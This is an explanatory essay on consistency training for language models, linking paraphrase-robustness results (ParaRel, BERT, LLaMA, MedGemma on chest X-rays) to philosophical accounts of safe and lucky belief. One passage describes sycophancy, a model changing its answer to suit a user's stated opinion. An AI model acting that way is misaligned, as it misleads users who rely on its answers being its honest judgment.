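# Consistency training and the modal safety of language model answers

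## When a right answer is lucky, and what consistency training changes

A language model is a program, trained on a large body of text, that produces text in reply to text. Its answer to a question often depends on things that should not matter, such as the exact wording. Consistency training is any training that pushes a model towards the same answer, or the same internal state, across inputs that should get the same answer. These inputs may be rewordings of one question, copies of it with an irrelevant cue added, or the identical question sampled several times.

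There is little doubt that consistency training can make answers more stable. It is harder to say whether it makes the right answers any less lucky, and that question is partly philosophical. Philosophers who study knowledge have long distinguished true beliefs that could easily have been false from those that could not, and this distinction fits the behaviour of language models rather well.

In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) use the question of whether cats are mammals to illustrate the problem. A model might reply "Yes" to the plain question but "No" when two negations are put in front of it ("Is it NOT the case that it is NOT true that ..."). The negations cancel, so "Yes" is right both times. Someone who saw only the first reply would think the model knew that cats are mammals. The second reply suggests that the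 first was right partly because of how the person happened to phrase the question.

### How often the wording decides

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, measured how common this is under ordinary rewording. They tested 13 models on factual questions from SimpleQA and TruthfulQA and mathematics questions from GSM8K and MATH-500. GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote several rewordings of each question, and automatic checks removed any that shared too many words with the original or changed its meaning. The researchers turned off random sampling so that only the wording could change a model's reply. They found mismatch rates of up to 23%, where the mismatch rate is the share of questions on which the verdict for the original wording differs from the most common verdict across the rewordings.

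That figure comes from the smallest models in the study. On the factual benchmarks, answers are graded correct, incorrect or not attempted, so some mismatches are only between a wrong answer and no answer. On TruthfulQA, Qwen-3 1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba, was right on 16.9% of questions both in the original wording and by majority over the wordings, but its mismatch rate was 23.1%. Based on the published flip rates, about 22 of the 385 questions went from right to not right and about 22 others went the opposite way. The other half of the mismatches were swaps between a wrong answer and no attempt. On MATH-500, where a reply is either right or wrong, the even smaller Qwen-3 0.6B had a mismatch rate of 23.3%, with roughly 14% of questions going from right to wrong and 9% from wrong to right. GPT-4.1, a much larger model, had mismatch rates of 14% on SimpleQA, 9% on TruthfulQA, 5%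 on MATH-500 and 3% on GSM8K.

It helps to keep three measures apart. *Consistency* is the share of wording pairs that get the same answer. *Accuracy* is the share of questions that the model answers correctly in a standard wording. *Consistent accuracy* is the share that it answers correctly in every wording. One can compute consistency without knowing a single right answer, which is much of its appeal as a training target. The other two need an answer key. On TruthfulQA, GPT-4.1 had an accuracy of 76.3% and a consistent accuracy of 58.5%, so nearly a quarter of its right answers failed under at least one rewording. Yet two wordings picked at random got the same verdict about 90% of the time. (Even that flatters the model a little, since two different wrong answers count as the same verdict.)

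Consistent accuracy is a strict measure, and faulty rewordings may explain some of the gap. Faghih and colleagues had people check about 1,250 of the rewordings, and the human judgements agreed with the automatic ones 92–98% of the time, depending on the benchmark. If one rewording in twenty changes the question, a question with eight rewordings has about a one-in-three chance of including a bad one. The researchers reran the GSM8K test with GPT-5 as an additional judge of whether the rewordings were equivalent. GPT-4.1's mismatch rate fell from 3.1% to 2.0%, while that of Qwen-3 0.6B rose from 17.7% to 18.8%. So the weak models' instability looks real, but bad rewordings probably caused a fair part of the strong models' instability on school arithmetic.

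Newer models handle plain rewording well. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) found that both models' answers kept the same central meaning across five reformulations of each of 15 questions about H5N1 bird flu. That is a small sample, but Gu and Chen found much the same with 350 yes-or-no style questions, each written in five versions. The models they tested got both the plain question and its passive-voice version right 94–100% of the time. Logical restatements caused more errors. GPT-5.4 answered 98.9% of the plain questions correctly but only 86.6% correctly in all five versions, and it got at least one version wrong for half of the questions built on nested negation. Giving GPT-5.4 more time to reason did not raise the total. The share it answered correctly in all five versions rose from 50% to 94% for nested negation but fell from 92% to 20%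 for questions about "all" and "some", because the model began to reply "Cannot be determined" when the answer could be determined.

### Safety and luck

Bertrand Russell described someone who looks at a clock that reads noon and concludes, correctly, that it is noon. But the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. He has a good reason for his true belief, yet hardly anyone would say he knows the time. Had he looked a few minutes earlier or later, he would have formed a false belief in the same way.

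One popular view among epistemologists is that a lucky right answer lacks safety. A belief is modally safe if it could not easily have been wrong, given how the believer formed it. The condition is called modal because it concerns what could have happened as well as what did. *The Safety Condition for Knowledge*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out the versions held by safety's three main defenders. All three versions refer to near possible worlds, which are ways things might have gone that differ little from how they did go.

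Ernest Sosa states safety as a conditional: if the person were to believe the thing, it would be true. On his reading, the belief must be true in every near world where the person arrives at it by the same method. A belief based on the stopped clock fails because in a near world the person checks the clock at five to twelve. Timothy Williamson holds that someone who knows could not easily have gone wrong in a similar case. Like Sosa, he allows no error in near cases, but he does not offer safety as a test for knowledge, since deciding which cases are similar depends partly on deciding whether the person knows. Duncan Pritchard is more lenient. He requires the belief to be true in all of the nearest worlds where the person forms it in the same way, and in most of the other near ones.

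Philosophers wrote these conditions with people in mind. Here, a model's "belief" means the answer it gives, and its "method" means whatever process in the model produces that answer. These definitions leave open whether models have beliefs.

A model that answers a question correctly in 97 of 100 near wordings fails the strict safety conditions of Sosa and Williamson, but may pass Pritchard's more lenient one if the three failures are far-fetched phrasings. Consistent accuracy is also a strict measure, because one failure disqualifies a question. Some philosophers deny that knowledge requires safety, but they can still use the concept to describe what goes wrong when a model is right in only one wording out of ten.

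Safety rules out what Mylan Engel called veritic luck, in which it is just luck that a belief is true, given the person's evidence. He contrasted it with luck in having the evidence in the first place. *Epistemic Luck*, also in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates the latter with a bank robber whose mask slips for a moment, so that the teller sees he is the president of the bank. The teller was lucky to see it, but she knows who robbed her. Pritchard later restated veritic luck in modal terms, so that a true belief is veritically lucky if it is false in nearly all near worlds in which the person forms it in the same way. An answer that is right in seven near wordings out of ten is neither safe nor, by Pritchard's formula, veritically lucky, and many of the unstable answers in the measurements above must be of this kind. It therefore seems best to treat veritic luck as a matter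 of degree.

### Three routes to the same answer

Suppose a model gives Canberra as the capital of Australia when the question is worded one way and Sydney when it is worded another. Developers have three main ways to make the answers consistent.

- **Paraphrase augmentation** adds reworded versions of documents or questions to the training data. Each rewording of the question about Australia comes with the answer "Canberra", which somebody took from a reliable source.
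- **A consistency loss** is a training penalty for differences between the model's outputs on inputs that should get the same answer. The penalty falls when both wordings yield "Canberra", and it falls just as far when both yield "Sydney".
- **Training on self-labels** has the model answer the question, often many times, and then treats one of its own answers, for instance the most frequent, as the correct one. No outside check comes in. If "Sydney" is the most frequent answer, the model trains on "Sydney".

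The boundaries between these methods are loose, since paraphrase augmentation becomes a form of self-labelling when it starts from the model's own answer instead of a reliable source. Whether a right answer is lucky depends on where, if anywhere, the training brings in correct information.

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, argue that all of these are ways of optimising one kind of objective. In slightly simplified notation, training looks for the model settings $\theta$ that minimise

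$$A(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[d(y_1, y_2)\big].$$

Here $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the model's outputs on two related inputs, and $d$ is a distance between them that is zero when they agree, so the second term is the expected disagreement. $A(\theta)$ is an ordinary training loss, which is low when the model does well on examples with known answers. A larger weight $\lambda$ makes agreement count for more relative to the known answers, and $\lambda = 0$ means no consistency training. In the simplest case, $d$ is 0 for a matching pair and 1 for any other, and the second term is one minus the consistency defined earlier.

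Pres and colleagues state this as a maximisation, with a consistency score in place of a distance. They also give a version that makes consistency a hard requirement, and another that pulls the model towards the nearest consistent set of outputs. In practice, people usually approximate the last version by generating answers, keeping the consistent ones and training on those, which is the self-label route.

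Their case for such objectives starts with failures that can't be seen in a single exchange. The main example is sycophancy, where a model changes its answer to suit the user's stated opinion. Each reply may look sensible, and the fault appears only when someone compares replies to different users. Ordinary training scores one input at a time, so it has no term for this. They add that it is often easier to say how two answers should relate than to say what the right answer is, and that a model can usually judge whether two answers agree. Developers are also running short of fresh human text, they argue, while relations between a model's own outputs are easy to produce. Another of their cases is sensitivity to paraphrase, which also makes it harder to measure what models can do, since scores then vary with the format of the test.

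They warn that a model can satisfy a consistency score in useless ways, for example by becoming so guarded that it never contradicts itself, and they conclude that consistency training should not be used alone. They would combine it with ordinary training, or apply it afterwards with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. They also acknowledge that it may reduce performance where an answer should vary with context. They consider it an open empirical question when consistency makes a model robust and when it produces "harmful rigidity".

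Given 100 yes-or-no questions, each in many wordings, a model can be perfectly consistent in $2^{100}$ ways, one for each assignment of answers to the questions, and exactly one of them is right throughout. The disagreement term is the same for all of them, so anything that favours the correct one has to come from $A(\theta)$ or from what the model learned beforehand. Answering "Yes" to everything is also perfectly consistent, and models do sometimes end up giving one answer to everything, an outcome known as collapse.

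### From the same answer to a safe answer

Still, there is a good argument that consistency training makes right answers safe, and it is short.

1. In this wording, the model's answer is right.
2. In every near wording, the model gives the same answer.
3. Every near wording asks the same question, so one answer is right for all of them.
4. Therefore the model's answer is right in every near wording.

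The argument is valid. If training makes a model give the same answer across wordings, including wordings not used in training, then rephrasing a question can no longer turn a right answer into a wrong one. Once consistency reaches 100%, accuracy and consistent accuracy are equal, but the argument doesn't establish how high they are. The same reasoning also applies to wrong answers, so a wrong answer would then be wrong in every near wording.

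Consistency across wordings also falls short of safety. Safety concerns every way in which the answer could easily have been wrong, and a change of wording is only one of them. A clock stopped at twelve consistently gives the same time, whether one reads it from the left or the right, with glasses or without, and at noon that time is correct. A belief formed by reading it at noon is still unsafe, because reading it five minutes later would have given the wrong time. For a language model, there are at least three kinds of near possibility to consider: another wording, a neighbouring question answered by the same method, and another training run.

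Consistency training aims to keep a model's answer stable across different wordings of a prompt, including changes to the text around the question as well as to the question itself. A model can be stable under some of these changes and not others. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, took 995 questions that the model Qwen3-30B answered correctly in all 30 of 30 samples. By the usual standard, the model knew these facts. When the researchers added misleading context, accuracy on the same questions fell from 100% to 33.8%. In one case the model always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union, until it saw other speakers agree on Jacob Palis. So agreement between repeated samples of one prompt is weak evidence even about other versions of the same prompt.

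Suppose a model answers "Paris" whenever anyone asks it for a capital. Its answer for France is right however the question is worded, but only by luck, like a stopped clock that happens to show the correct time. Asking it for the capital of Germany reveals this.

Safety theorists came to this range through a puzzle about mathematics. Hirvelä's *Global Safety* describes Paige, who works out 12 × 13 on a broken calculator that generates answers at random, and gets 156. Paige plainly does not know the product, yet her belief passes the simple versions of safety, because 12 × 13 is 156 in every possible world and so the belief is never false. The simple versions go wrong for language models in much the same way. With random sampling off, the same model gives the same reply to the same prompt every time. If the reply is true and the fact could not easily have been different, there is no near world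 in which that model gives that reply to that prompt and is wrong. Every such answer would be safe by these versions, however the model came by it.

The remedy in both cases is to count other beliefs that the same method could easily have produced. Philosophers disagree about how many to count. Pritchard's later version counts anything the person might have come to believe on the same basis. Williamson counts beliefs close to the actual one, held on a close basis, but doesn't define "close". Hirvelä would count the false beliefs that one could easily have reached in the same inquiry by the same competent method. If answers to every possible question count, no model has a safe answer to anything, since all models err somewhere. If only answers to the identical question count, every stable right answer is safe. It seems right to count something in between, such as answers about other capitals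 or other products of two-digit numbers.

Some evidence suggests that neighbours matter in practice. Xu and colleagues built a set of 2,000 facts, each with about eight related ones. They scored each fact by multiplying how often a model got it right by the geometric average of how often the model got the related facts right, and looked only at facts that the model got right in every sample. When the models were shown a single misleading item, accuracy fell by 11 to 19 points across four models on the 35% of facts with the highest scores, and by 23 to 29 points on the 35% with the lowest. This is a correlation, and the models may simply have met the higher-scoring facts more often in training. But answers in the two groups were equally stable to begin with, so stability could not have distinguished them.

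The objectives of consistency training need not stop at rewordings. Pres and colleagues include relations between different questions, so that a model which calls one statement true would have to call any statement that contradicts it false. Such training reaches some neighbours but cannot reach all of them, because a set of answers can be fully consistent and still false, and because many neighbours have no logical bearing on one another. For example, a correct answer about the capital of France does not contradict a mistaken answer about the capital of Germany.

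**Another training run.** A model's parameters depend on which documents it was trained on, their order, and random numbers drawn during training. Retraining it with small changes will change some of its answers. *Global Safety* adapts an analogous case from Alvin Goldman. Tom, who feels feverish, takes a thermometer at random from a box that he has every reason to trust. It correctly reads 38.2 °C, but all the others in the box are faulty. This thermometer will stay right however often Tom uses it, yet Hirvelä concludes that he doesn't know his temperature, because he could so easily have picked another. Philosophers disagree about whether luck in acquiring a method prevents it from giving knowledge. Either way, testing the finished model with more wordings is like taking more readings with Tom's thermometer, and doesn't show whether another training run would have produced the same answer.

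### A hundred questions

A made-up example shows what happens to lucky right answers when training removes variation between wordings. A model answers 100 questions, each asked in ten wordings. It answers 50 correctly in all ten (stable right) and gives the same wrong answer in all ten to another 20 (stable wrong). The other 30 are variable, and on each of these the model alternates between the right answer and one particular wrong answer. It is right in seven wordings out of ten on 20 of them, and in three out of ten on the other 10.

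If the standard wording is no easier than the others, accuracy should be about 50 + 14 + 3 = 67%. Consistent accuracy is 50%. For a variable question, 24 of the 45 pairs of wordings agree, so consistency over the whole set is 86%. If training then makes the model always give its most frequent answer to each variable question, 20 of these questions become stable right and 10 become stable wrong.

The result depends on how many of the 30 variable questions the model leans towards answering correctly, so the table also includes a harder set, in which it leans towards the right answer on 10 and the wrong answer on 20.

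| | First set, before | First set, after | Harder set, before | Harder set, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable right | 50 | 70 | 50 | 60 |
| Variable | 30 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Stable wrong | 20 | 30 | 20 | 40 |
| Consistency | 86% | 100% | 86% | 100% |
| Accuracy | 67% | 70% | 63% | 60% |
| Consistent accuracy | 50% | 70% | 50% | 60% |

In the harder set, the model becomes less accurate on normally worded questions, while consistency and consistent accuracy both rise. Consistent accuracy cannot fall under this procedure, because the stable right answers don't change and some variable answers become stably right. A developer who reported only those two measures would therefore report an improvement in either set. The harm appears in the row for stable wrong answers, which double in the harder set. Before training, a user who asked one of those variable questions in two different wordings had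 a nearly even chance of getting two different answers, which would have warned them that the model was unreliable on that question. After training, both wordings get the same answer, so the user no longer gets that warning.

Results from Faghih and colleagues help show which of the two sets is more realistic. They computed how often the most common verdict across wordings is "correct", though they did not train a model. This is roughly the accuracy a model would have if training made it settle on its majority answer to each question. For GPT-4.1 on TruthfulQA, the figure was 75.1%. Consistent accuracy would thus rise from 58.5% to about 75%, while accuracy would fall from 76.3% to about 75%, with about 4.4 points of right answers lost and 3.2 gained. Across all 52 combinations of model and benchmark, the change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 4.7 points to a gain of 3.8, and about three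 quarters of the combinations showed a loss. This evidence is limited because the most common verdict can combine several different wrong answers, and a benchmark's own wording may have an advantage over hasty rewrites of it. Still, it suggests that settling on the majority answer across wordings makes answers much more stable but improves accuracy little or not at all.

So far the example has assumed that training always finds each question's most frequent answer. Real training uses only some of the possible wordings. Suppose it draws five of the ten at random and fixes the model's answer to whichever is more frequent among those five. If the model used to get a question right in seven wordings out of ten, it becomes right in every wording in 231 of the 252 possible draws, or eleven times in twelve. The chance of error falls from three in ten, over wordings, to one in twelve, over training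 runs. If the model used to get a question right in only three wordings out of ten, the draw favours the right answer one time in twelve, and the model then gives that answer in all ten wordings. This answer counts towards consistent accuracy. But eleven of twelve runs of the same training would have made the model wrong in every wording, so if other training runs count as near possibilities, the answer fits Pritchard's definition of veritic luck better than it did before consistency training.

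## A consistency loss for BERT

In the made-up example, training did not change the stable correct answers. A real consistency loss can damage them, because it changes parameters that the model uses for all its answers. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) reports the first full test of such a loss. One version of the training raised consistency from 58.2% to 80.8% but cut consistent accuracy from 27.3% to 9.1%.

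The experiment used BERT, which Google released in 2018 and which cannot hold a conversation or decline to answer. Google trained it to predict words hidden in ordinary text, so researchers ask it for a fact by giving it a sentence with a gap, such as "Homeland premiered on ___". The experiment is dated, but its results are unusually easy to interpret because Elazar and colleagues removed the parts of their training one at a time and reported what each removal did.

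### One fact, several patterns

Their data set, ParaRel, has 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations. For place of birth, the patterns include "X was born in Y" and "X is native to Y", and the pairs of X and Y come from a database linked to Wikipedia. The researchers took patterns from earlier data sets and from Wikipedia, and wrote more themselves. Graduate students who checked a sample agreed in 95.5% of cases that the patterns were paraphrases. To measure consistency, the researchers used the 31 relations in which each X has a single right Y. They limited BERT's answers to a list of candidates for each relation, so that it could not complete "Homeland premiered on" with "television".

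BERT-large, the larger of the two standard versions, correctly completed "Adriaan Pauw was born in ___" with Amsterdam, but it gave Madagascar when the pattern used "is native to" and Luxembourg when it used "is a ___-born person". For three phrasings of who made Yahoo! Messenger, it gave the same wrong answer, "Microsoft". Over the 31 relations, its accuracy was 48.1% on one standard pattern per relation, and its consistent accuracy was 29.5%.

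### The loss

For a given X, each pattern yields a probability for every candidate answer. Ideally the loss would check whether the most probable answers match, but a match is all or nothing, and training works by small adjustments that need a smoothly changing target. Elazar and colleagues therefore compared the whole distributions, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The KL divergence of Q from P is the average, over answers drawn from P, of the logarithm of how many times likelier P makes the answer than Q does:

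$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Since $D(P\|Q)$ and $D(Q\|P)$ generally differ, the loss adds them together, and it does so for every pair of patterns:

$$L_c = \sum_{m<n} \big[D(Q_m\|Q_n) + D(Q_n\|Q_m)\big], \qquad L = \lambda L_c + L_{\text{MLM}}.$$

$Q_n$ is the distribution over candidates for pattern $n$, and $L_{\text{MLM}}$ is BERT's ordinary masked-word loss, which is low when the model guesses hidden words correctly. The objective is the general one from the previous section, with $L_{\text{MLM}}$ in place of $A(\theta)$. The researchers computed $L_{\text{MLM}}$ on sentences built from the same patterns, presumably complete and true ones such as "Seinfeld premiered on NBC". If so, this term is itself a form of paraphrase augmentation, and it is the part of the objective that trains the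 model on the correct answers.

The loss compares probability distributions rather than answers, so it can be tiny when the answers differ and large when they agree. Suppose there are two candidates, with probabilities of 51% and 49% in one wording and 49% and 51% in another. The model's answer changes, but the two-way divergence is only 0.0016. If the probabilities are instead 99% and 1% in one wording and 70% and 30% in the other, the answer stays the same but the divergence is about 1.09. A model can also reduce the loss by becoming equally unsure in every wording.

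### What each part of the training did

Elazar and colleagues trained BERT-base, the smaller version, on three relations: the original language of a work, what a thing is named after, and the network that first broadcast a programme. They used three other relations to choose among settings and tested on the remaining 25. They avoided training on the many ParaRel relations that concern places, in case the model learned answers that would help it in the test.

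| | Accuracy | Consistency | Consistent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, no extra training | 45.6% | 58.2% | 27.3% |
| Full training | 47.4% | 64.0% | 33.2% |
| Without the consistency loss | 46.9% | 60.9% | 30.9% |
| Consistency loss over the whole vocabulary | 46.5% | 62.0% | 31.1% |
| Without the masked-word loss | 16.9% | 80.8% | 9.1% |
| Always the commonest answer | 24.4% | 100% | 24.4% |

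The full training improved all three measures on relations it had not covered. Masked-word training alone produced 3.6 points of the 5.9-point gain in consistent accuracy, which suggests that much of the benefit came from training on reworded text, a method with its own literature. Adding the consistency loss produced the other 2.3 points, but nearly all of that disappeared when the loss compared probabilities over BERT's whole vocabulary instead of the candidate answers.

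The researchers found the improvement over BERT-base statistically significant, but report no test of the 2.3-point difference. They also trained BERT-base and the improved model to answer questions about passages of text, and the two did equally well on the original and reworded questions. These results are fairly weak evidence that the consistency loss itself made right answers safer, even against rewording.

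Removing the masked-word loss had a much larger effect. BERT became far more consistent, but its accuracy fell by nearly two thirds, to below what it would have scored by always giving the most common answer. The remaining right answers were no more robust to rewording than before. About 54% of them stayed right in every wording, compared with 60% for BERT-base.

By a rough estimate, the share of pairs that agreed on a wrong answer was at least twice as high after this training as for BERT-base. If the other patterns are no easier than the standard one, at most 16.9% of pairs can have agreed on the right answer after this training, so at least 64% of all pairs agreed on a wrong one. For BERT-base, that share was at most 31%.

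### Why a constant answer satisfies the loss

Elazar and colleagues suggest that masked-word training keeps the model from forgetting what it knew. That would explain the drop in accuracy, but the rise in agreement follows from the loss itself. If a model ignores its input and always produces the same distribution $Q$, every term in the loss is $D(Q\|Q)$, which is zero. KL divergence is never negative, so no model can score lower. *Noise Augmented Fine Tuning for Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) includes a short proof that a KL consistency loss is zero exactly when the two distributions are equal, whatever they contain.

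A model that answered every prompt correctly, however it was worded, would also have a loss of zero. But it would have to separate wording from facts and discard only the wording, which is harder than discarding both. The loss compares answers about Adriaan Pauw only with other answers about Adriaan Pauw, so no term in it rises when the model starts giving everyone the same birthplace.

This collapse was only partial in BERT without the masked-word loss, since a fifth of its pairs still disagreed. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) saw the extreme case in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, where a medical model trained on a consistency loss alone came to answer "Yes" to every question.

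The most-common-answer row in the table shows how a model would score if it collapsed to a single answer for each relation and that answer happened to be a good guess. This baseline uses no language model. For each relation, it always gives the answer that occurs most often in the data, so it is 100% consistent, and it is right about a quarter of the time.

Suppose the most common birthplace in the data is Paris. The rule then behaves like the model that answers "Paris" to every question about a capital. It is right about the French composer Claude Arrieu, who was born there, and wrong about Adriaan Pauw. Its answer about Arrieu is stable but right only by luck, because it might have been wrong if the data had contained a few more people born in London.

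Consistent accuracy does not expose this kind of luck. On that measure, the rule scored only 2.9 points below BERT-base. Over all 31 relations it scored 23.1%, higher than three of the seven language models that Elazar and colleagues tested. A consistent accuracy score therefore means little unless it is compared with the score of a constant answer.

### Accuracy and consistency

Before any extra training, each model was usually more consistent on the relations where it was more accurate, with a correlation between 0.67 and 0.82 depending on the model. Consistency is therefore a useful clue to whether a model's answers can be trusted when it hasn't had the extra training.

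Part of the correlation is arithmetic, because each fact has only one right answer and so any two right answers agree. If a model is right 90% of the time in every pattern of a relation, at least 80% of pairs must agree. Wrong answers can also agree. Where BERT-large got a fact wrong in every pattern, 48.1% of pairs still agreed. Some easy facts, such as who makes the Nokia N9, also raise both measures.

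The correlation also doesn't show that making a model more consistent will make it more accurate. BERT without the masked-word loss is a direct counterexample. *RoParQ* (Choi, 2025) found a milder one in a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B. Choi trained three small models to restate a question, reword it and check that the answer stayed the same. On general knowledge, all three became more accurate and more consistent. On mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B became more consistent while its accuracy fell from 73.8% to 68.5%, and Mistral-7B became more accurate but slightly less consistent.

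### Corrected data and newer models

ParaRel contained some duplicate entries that could cause a model to be marked wrong for a right answer. For instance, it listed both Sony and Nintendo as the maker of the SNES-CD. *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (Hagström, Saynova and colleagues, 2023) removed such duplicates and dropped one relation. The resulting dataset, ParaRel\*, has 30 relations and 21,830 facts, and BERT's scores on it were almost the same as on ParaRel.

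They also tested LLaMA, a family of much larger models from Meta. The biggest, with 65 billion parameters, had an accuracy of 75%, a consistency of 71% and a consistent accuracy of 43%, compared with 48%, 60% and 29% for BERT-large. But its right answers were no more robust to rewording. About 57% of them held up in every wording, compared with about 60% for BERT-large. Some of the inconsistency comes from the patterns, since a few produce awkward English such as "died at Edinburgh", and all the models were less consistent on those.

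On facts that a model got wrong in every pattern, consistency levelled off at about 50% as LLaMA grew.

Retrieving text improved consistency more than increasing model size did. Atlas, a model that retrieves passages from Wikipedia before answering, reached a consistency of 74% with only 330 million parameters. Hagström and colleagues then gave it the same passages for every wording of a question. When the passages were relevant, consistency rose to 79% and consistent accuracy rose from 42% to 48%. When they were about a different subject, consistency fell to 61% and accuracy fell from 80% to 42%.

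Some of the same researchers later used ParaRel's patterns to study where stable answers come from. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) gave models sentences about invented people. GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, had Ukraine among its top three guesses for the citizenship of "Serok Nuvrome" in six patterns, and Canada for "Balo Windhair" in five. The researchers traced the Ukraine guess to the sound of the name and the Canada guess to the phrasing, which produces Canada even when "He" or "She" replaces the name. If Windhair were a real Canadian, the answer would be stable and correct but would still come from the phrasing.

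The model also used different internal processes to produce these answers. Saynova and colleagues scrambled the model's internal signals for the subject's name, then restored them one location at a time to see which brought the answer back. For facts the model had probably memorised, signals in the middle layers at the end of the name mattered most. For answers based on surface cues, no single location stood out. This matters for modal safety because two equally stable answers can come from methods of very different reliability.

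More recent models still fail to answer many questions correctly once they are reworded, even when they got the original right. Faghih and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 answered 38.3% of SimpleQA questions correctly in the original wording but only 25.0% in every wording. When Qwen-3 32B reasoned at length before answering TruthfulQA questions, about 85% of its right answers stayed right in every wording, compared with about 68% without such reasoning, though the two sets of questions were not identical. Reasoning did not help on SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts. The share of questions answered correctly in every wording was 1.6% without it and 0.8% with it.

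## A consistency loss for a model reading chest X-rays

Sadanandan and Behzadan asked MedGemma-4B, a small Google model that answers questions about medical images, two questions about the same chest X-ray. It answered "Is there pleural effusion?" with a strong yes and "Is pleural fluid present?" with a slight no. The questions mean the same thing, since a pleural effusion is a build-up of fluid around the lungs. The researchers measured the strength of each answer by its margin, the log probability of "Yes" minus the log probability of "No". The margin was 8.75 for the first question, or odds of about 6,300 to 1 for yes, and −0.625 for the second, or odds of nearly 2 to 1 for no.

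X-rays also make it easy to vary more than the wording. Asking the same question about another patient's X-ray gives a neighbouring question that the model answers by the same method.

### A model that always says yes

The researchers first trained the model with only a consistency loss, a two-way KL divergence like the one used on BERT but over just two candidate answers, "Yes" and "No". Within one pass through the training data, the model collapsed to answering "Yes" to every question, which brings this loss to zero.

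The always-yes model is perfectly consistent, but its accuracy and consistent accuracy are both 50%, because the right answer is yes for 79 of the 158 test questions. The original model's accuracy was 84.2%.

None of the 79 right answers depends on the image. When a patient does have an effusion, the model correctly says yes in every wording, but it would also have said yes if the patient's lungs had been clear or if the doctor had opened the next patient's X-ray by mistake. Such an answer fails even the simple versions of safety that the broken calculator passed, because a patient's lungs could easily have been different, while the value of 12 × 13 could not.

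### Adding the right answers

To prevent the collapse, Sadanandan and Behzadan added a term that uses the correct answer $y$ from the data set:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[D(P\|P') + D(P'\|P)\big] + \lambda\big[-\log P(y) - \log P'(y)\big].$$

$P$ and $P'$ are the model's yes/no probabilities for the two wordings, and the researchers set $\lambda$ to 1. In early trials a larger $\lambda$ reduced the gain in consistency, and a smaller one risked partial collapse.

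The second term penalizes constant answers. A model that always gives "Yes" a probability of 100% receives an infinite penalty whenever the correct answer is no. If half the correct answers are yes, the best constant policy gives each answer a probability of 50%, for a penalty of $2\log 2$, or about 1.39, per pair of wordings. The penalty is zero when the model gives the correct answer a probability of 100% in both wordings.

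That last model also has a consistency loss of zero, so the label term already rewards agreement on any question the model can learn to answer. The consistency term matters most on questions the model can't learn to answer, where it still pushes the model to give both wordings the same answer, whatever that answer is.

The training used 500 pairs of wordings from MIMIC-CXR, a collection of X-rays from a Boston hospital. The researchers changed only about 0.1% of the model's parameters, by attaching small trainable components called adapters to layers 15–19 of its 34 language layers. They did not change the part that processes images.

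A question flips if at least one rewording changes the model's answer. The number of test questions that flipped fell from 23 to 7 out of 158, and the average difference in margin between wordings fell from 1.63 to 0.33. Accuracy fell from 84.2% to 82.3%, or from 133 right answers to about 130.

The fall in flips is probably real. Even if all seven remaining flips were on questions that had been stable before, a paired test would put the probability of a fall this large arising by chance at about 1 in 200. The change in accuracy is much less certain. With so few questions, a rough 95% interval runs from a loss of ten points to a gain of six. The published counts are also slightly inconsistent. After training, the model said yes 76 times and no 82 times, and with 79 questions of each kind, the number of right answers must then be odd.

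### Where the stabilised answers went

Sixteen fewer questions flipped, and about three fewer answers were right. Making the answers stable therefore brought no net gain in right answers.

When a model flips its answer to a yes/no question, one of the two answers is right and the other is wrong. Before training, the model flipped between wordings of each of the 23 questions, so training could have made it settle on either answer. The published totals set only loose limits on how often it settled on the right one. The limits below assume that the researchers scored accuracy on the original wording.

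| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Stable right | 110–133 | 123–130 |
| Variable | 23 | 7 |
| Stable wrong | 2–25 | 21–28 |

Stable wrong answers might have risen from 2 to 28 or fallen from 25 to 21. If the model correctly answered the original wording of half of the variable questions both before and after training, stable right answers rose by about 5 and stable wrong answers by about 11.

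A cross-tabulation would settle the matter. For each of the 23 questions, it would show whether the model answered the original wording correctly before training, and whether afterwards it was right in every wording, wrong in every wording or still variable. The researchers already had the answers needed to make this table, but the paper does not include it.

Some medical studies do publish simpler paired counts. *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) compared MedGemma-4B with and without retrieved documents. The model got 124 questions right only with the documents and 148 right only without them, so 272 answers changed between right and wrong, but the net loss was only 24. Average accuracy can also hide changes caused by rewording. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) tested four systems that read pathology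 slides and found that rewording changed 8–23% of answers with no detectable effect on accuracy.

### A second hospital

Sadanandan and Behzadan also tested their adapter on 250 questions from PadChest, a Spanish collection of X-rays that they had not used in training. Flips fell from 13.6% to 7.8%, and accuracy rose from 66.4% to 69.4%. The sample is again small, and neither 7.8% nor 69.4% of 250 is a whole number of questions. On its face, this result is still better than the one from Boston, because the answers became more stable and slightly more accurate.

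A larger PadChest test comes closer to the missing table. In *Consistent but Dangerous* (2026), Sadanandan and Behzadan sorted 861 questions by whether the answer was stable under rewording and whether it changed when they removed the image. They also gave the accuracy of each group, and multiplying the two yields these approximate counts:

| | Original model | Adapters in layers 15–19 | Adapters in all layers |
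|---|---|---|---|
| Stable right | 80 | 467 | 288 |
| Variable | 703 | 375 | 205 |
| Stable wrong | 78 | 19 | 368 |

The two adapted models had the same training objective and differed only in which layers the researchers changed. Stable wrong answers fell by three quarters in one model and rose nearly fivefold in the other, which was the more consistent of the two. These are totals, so they don't show what happened to any individual question. The paper describes the training as using the consistency term alone and doesn't mention labels.

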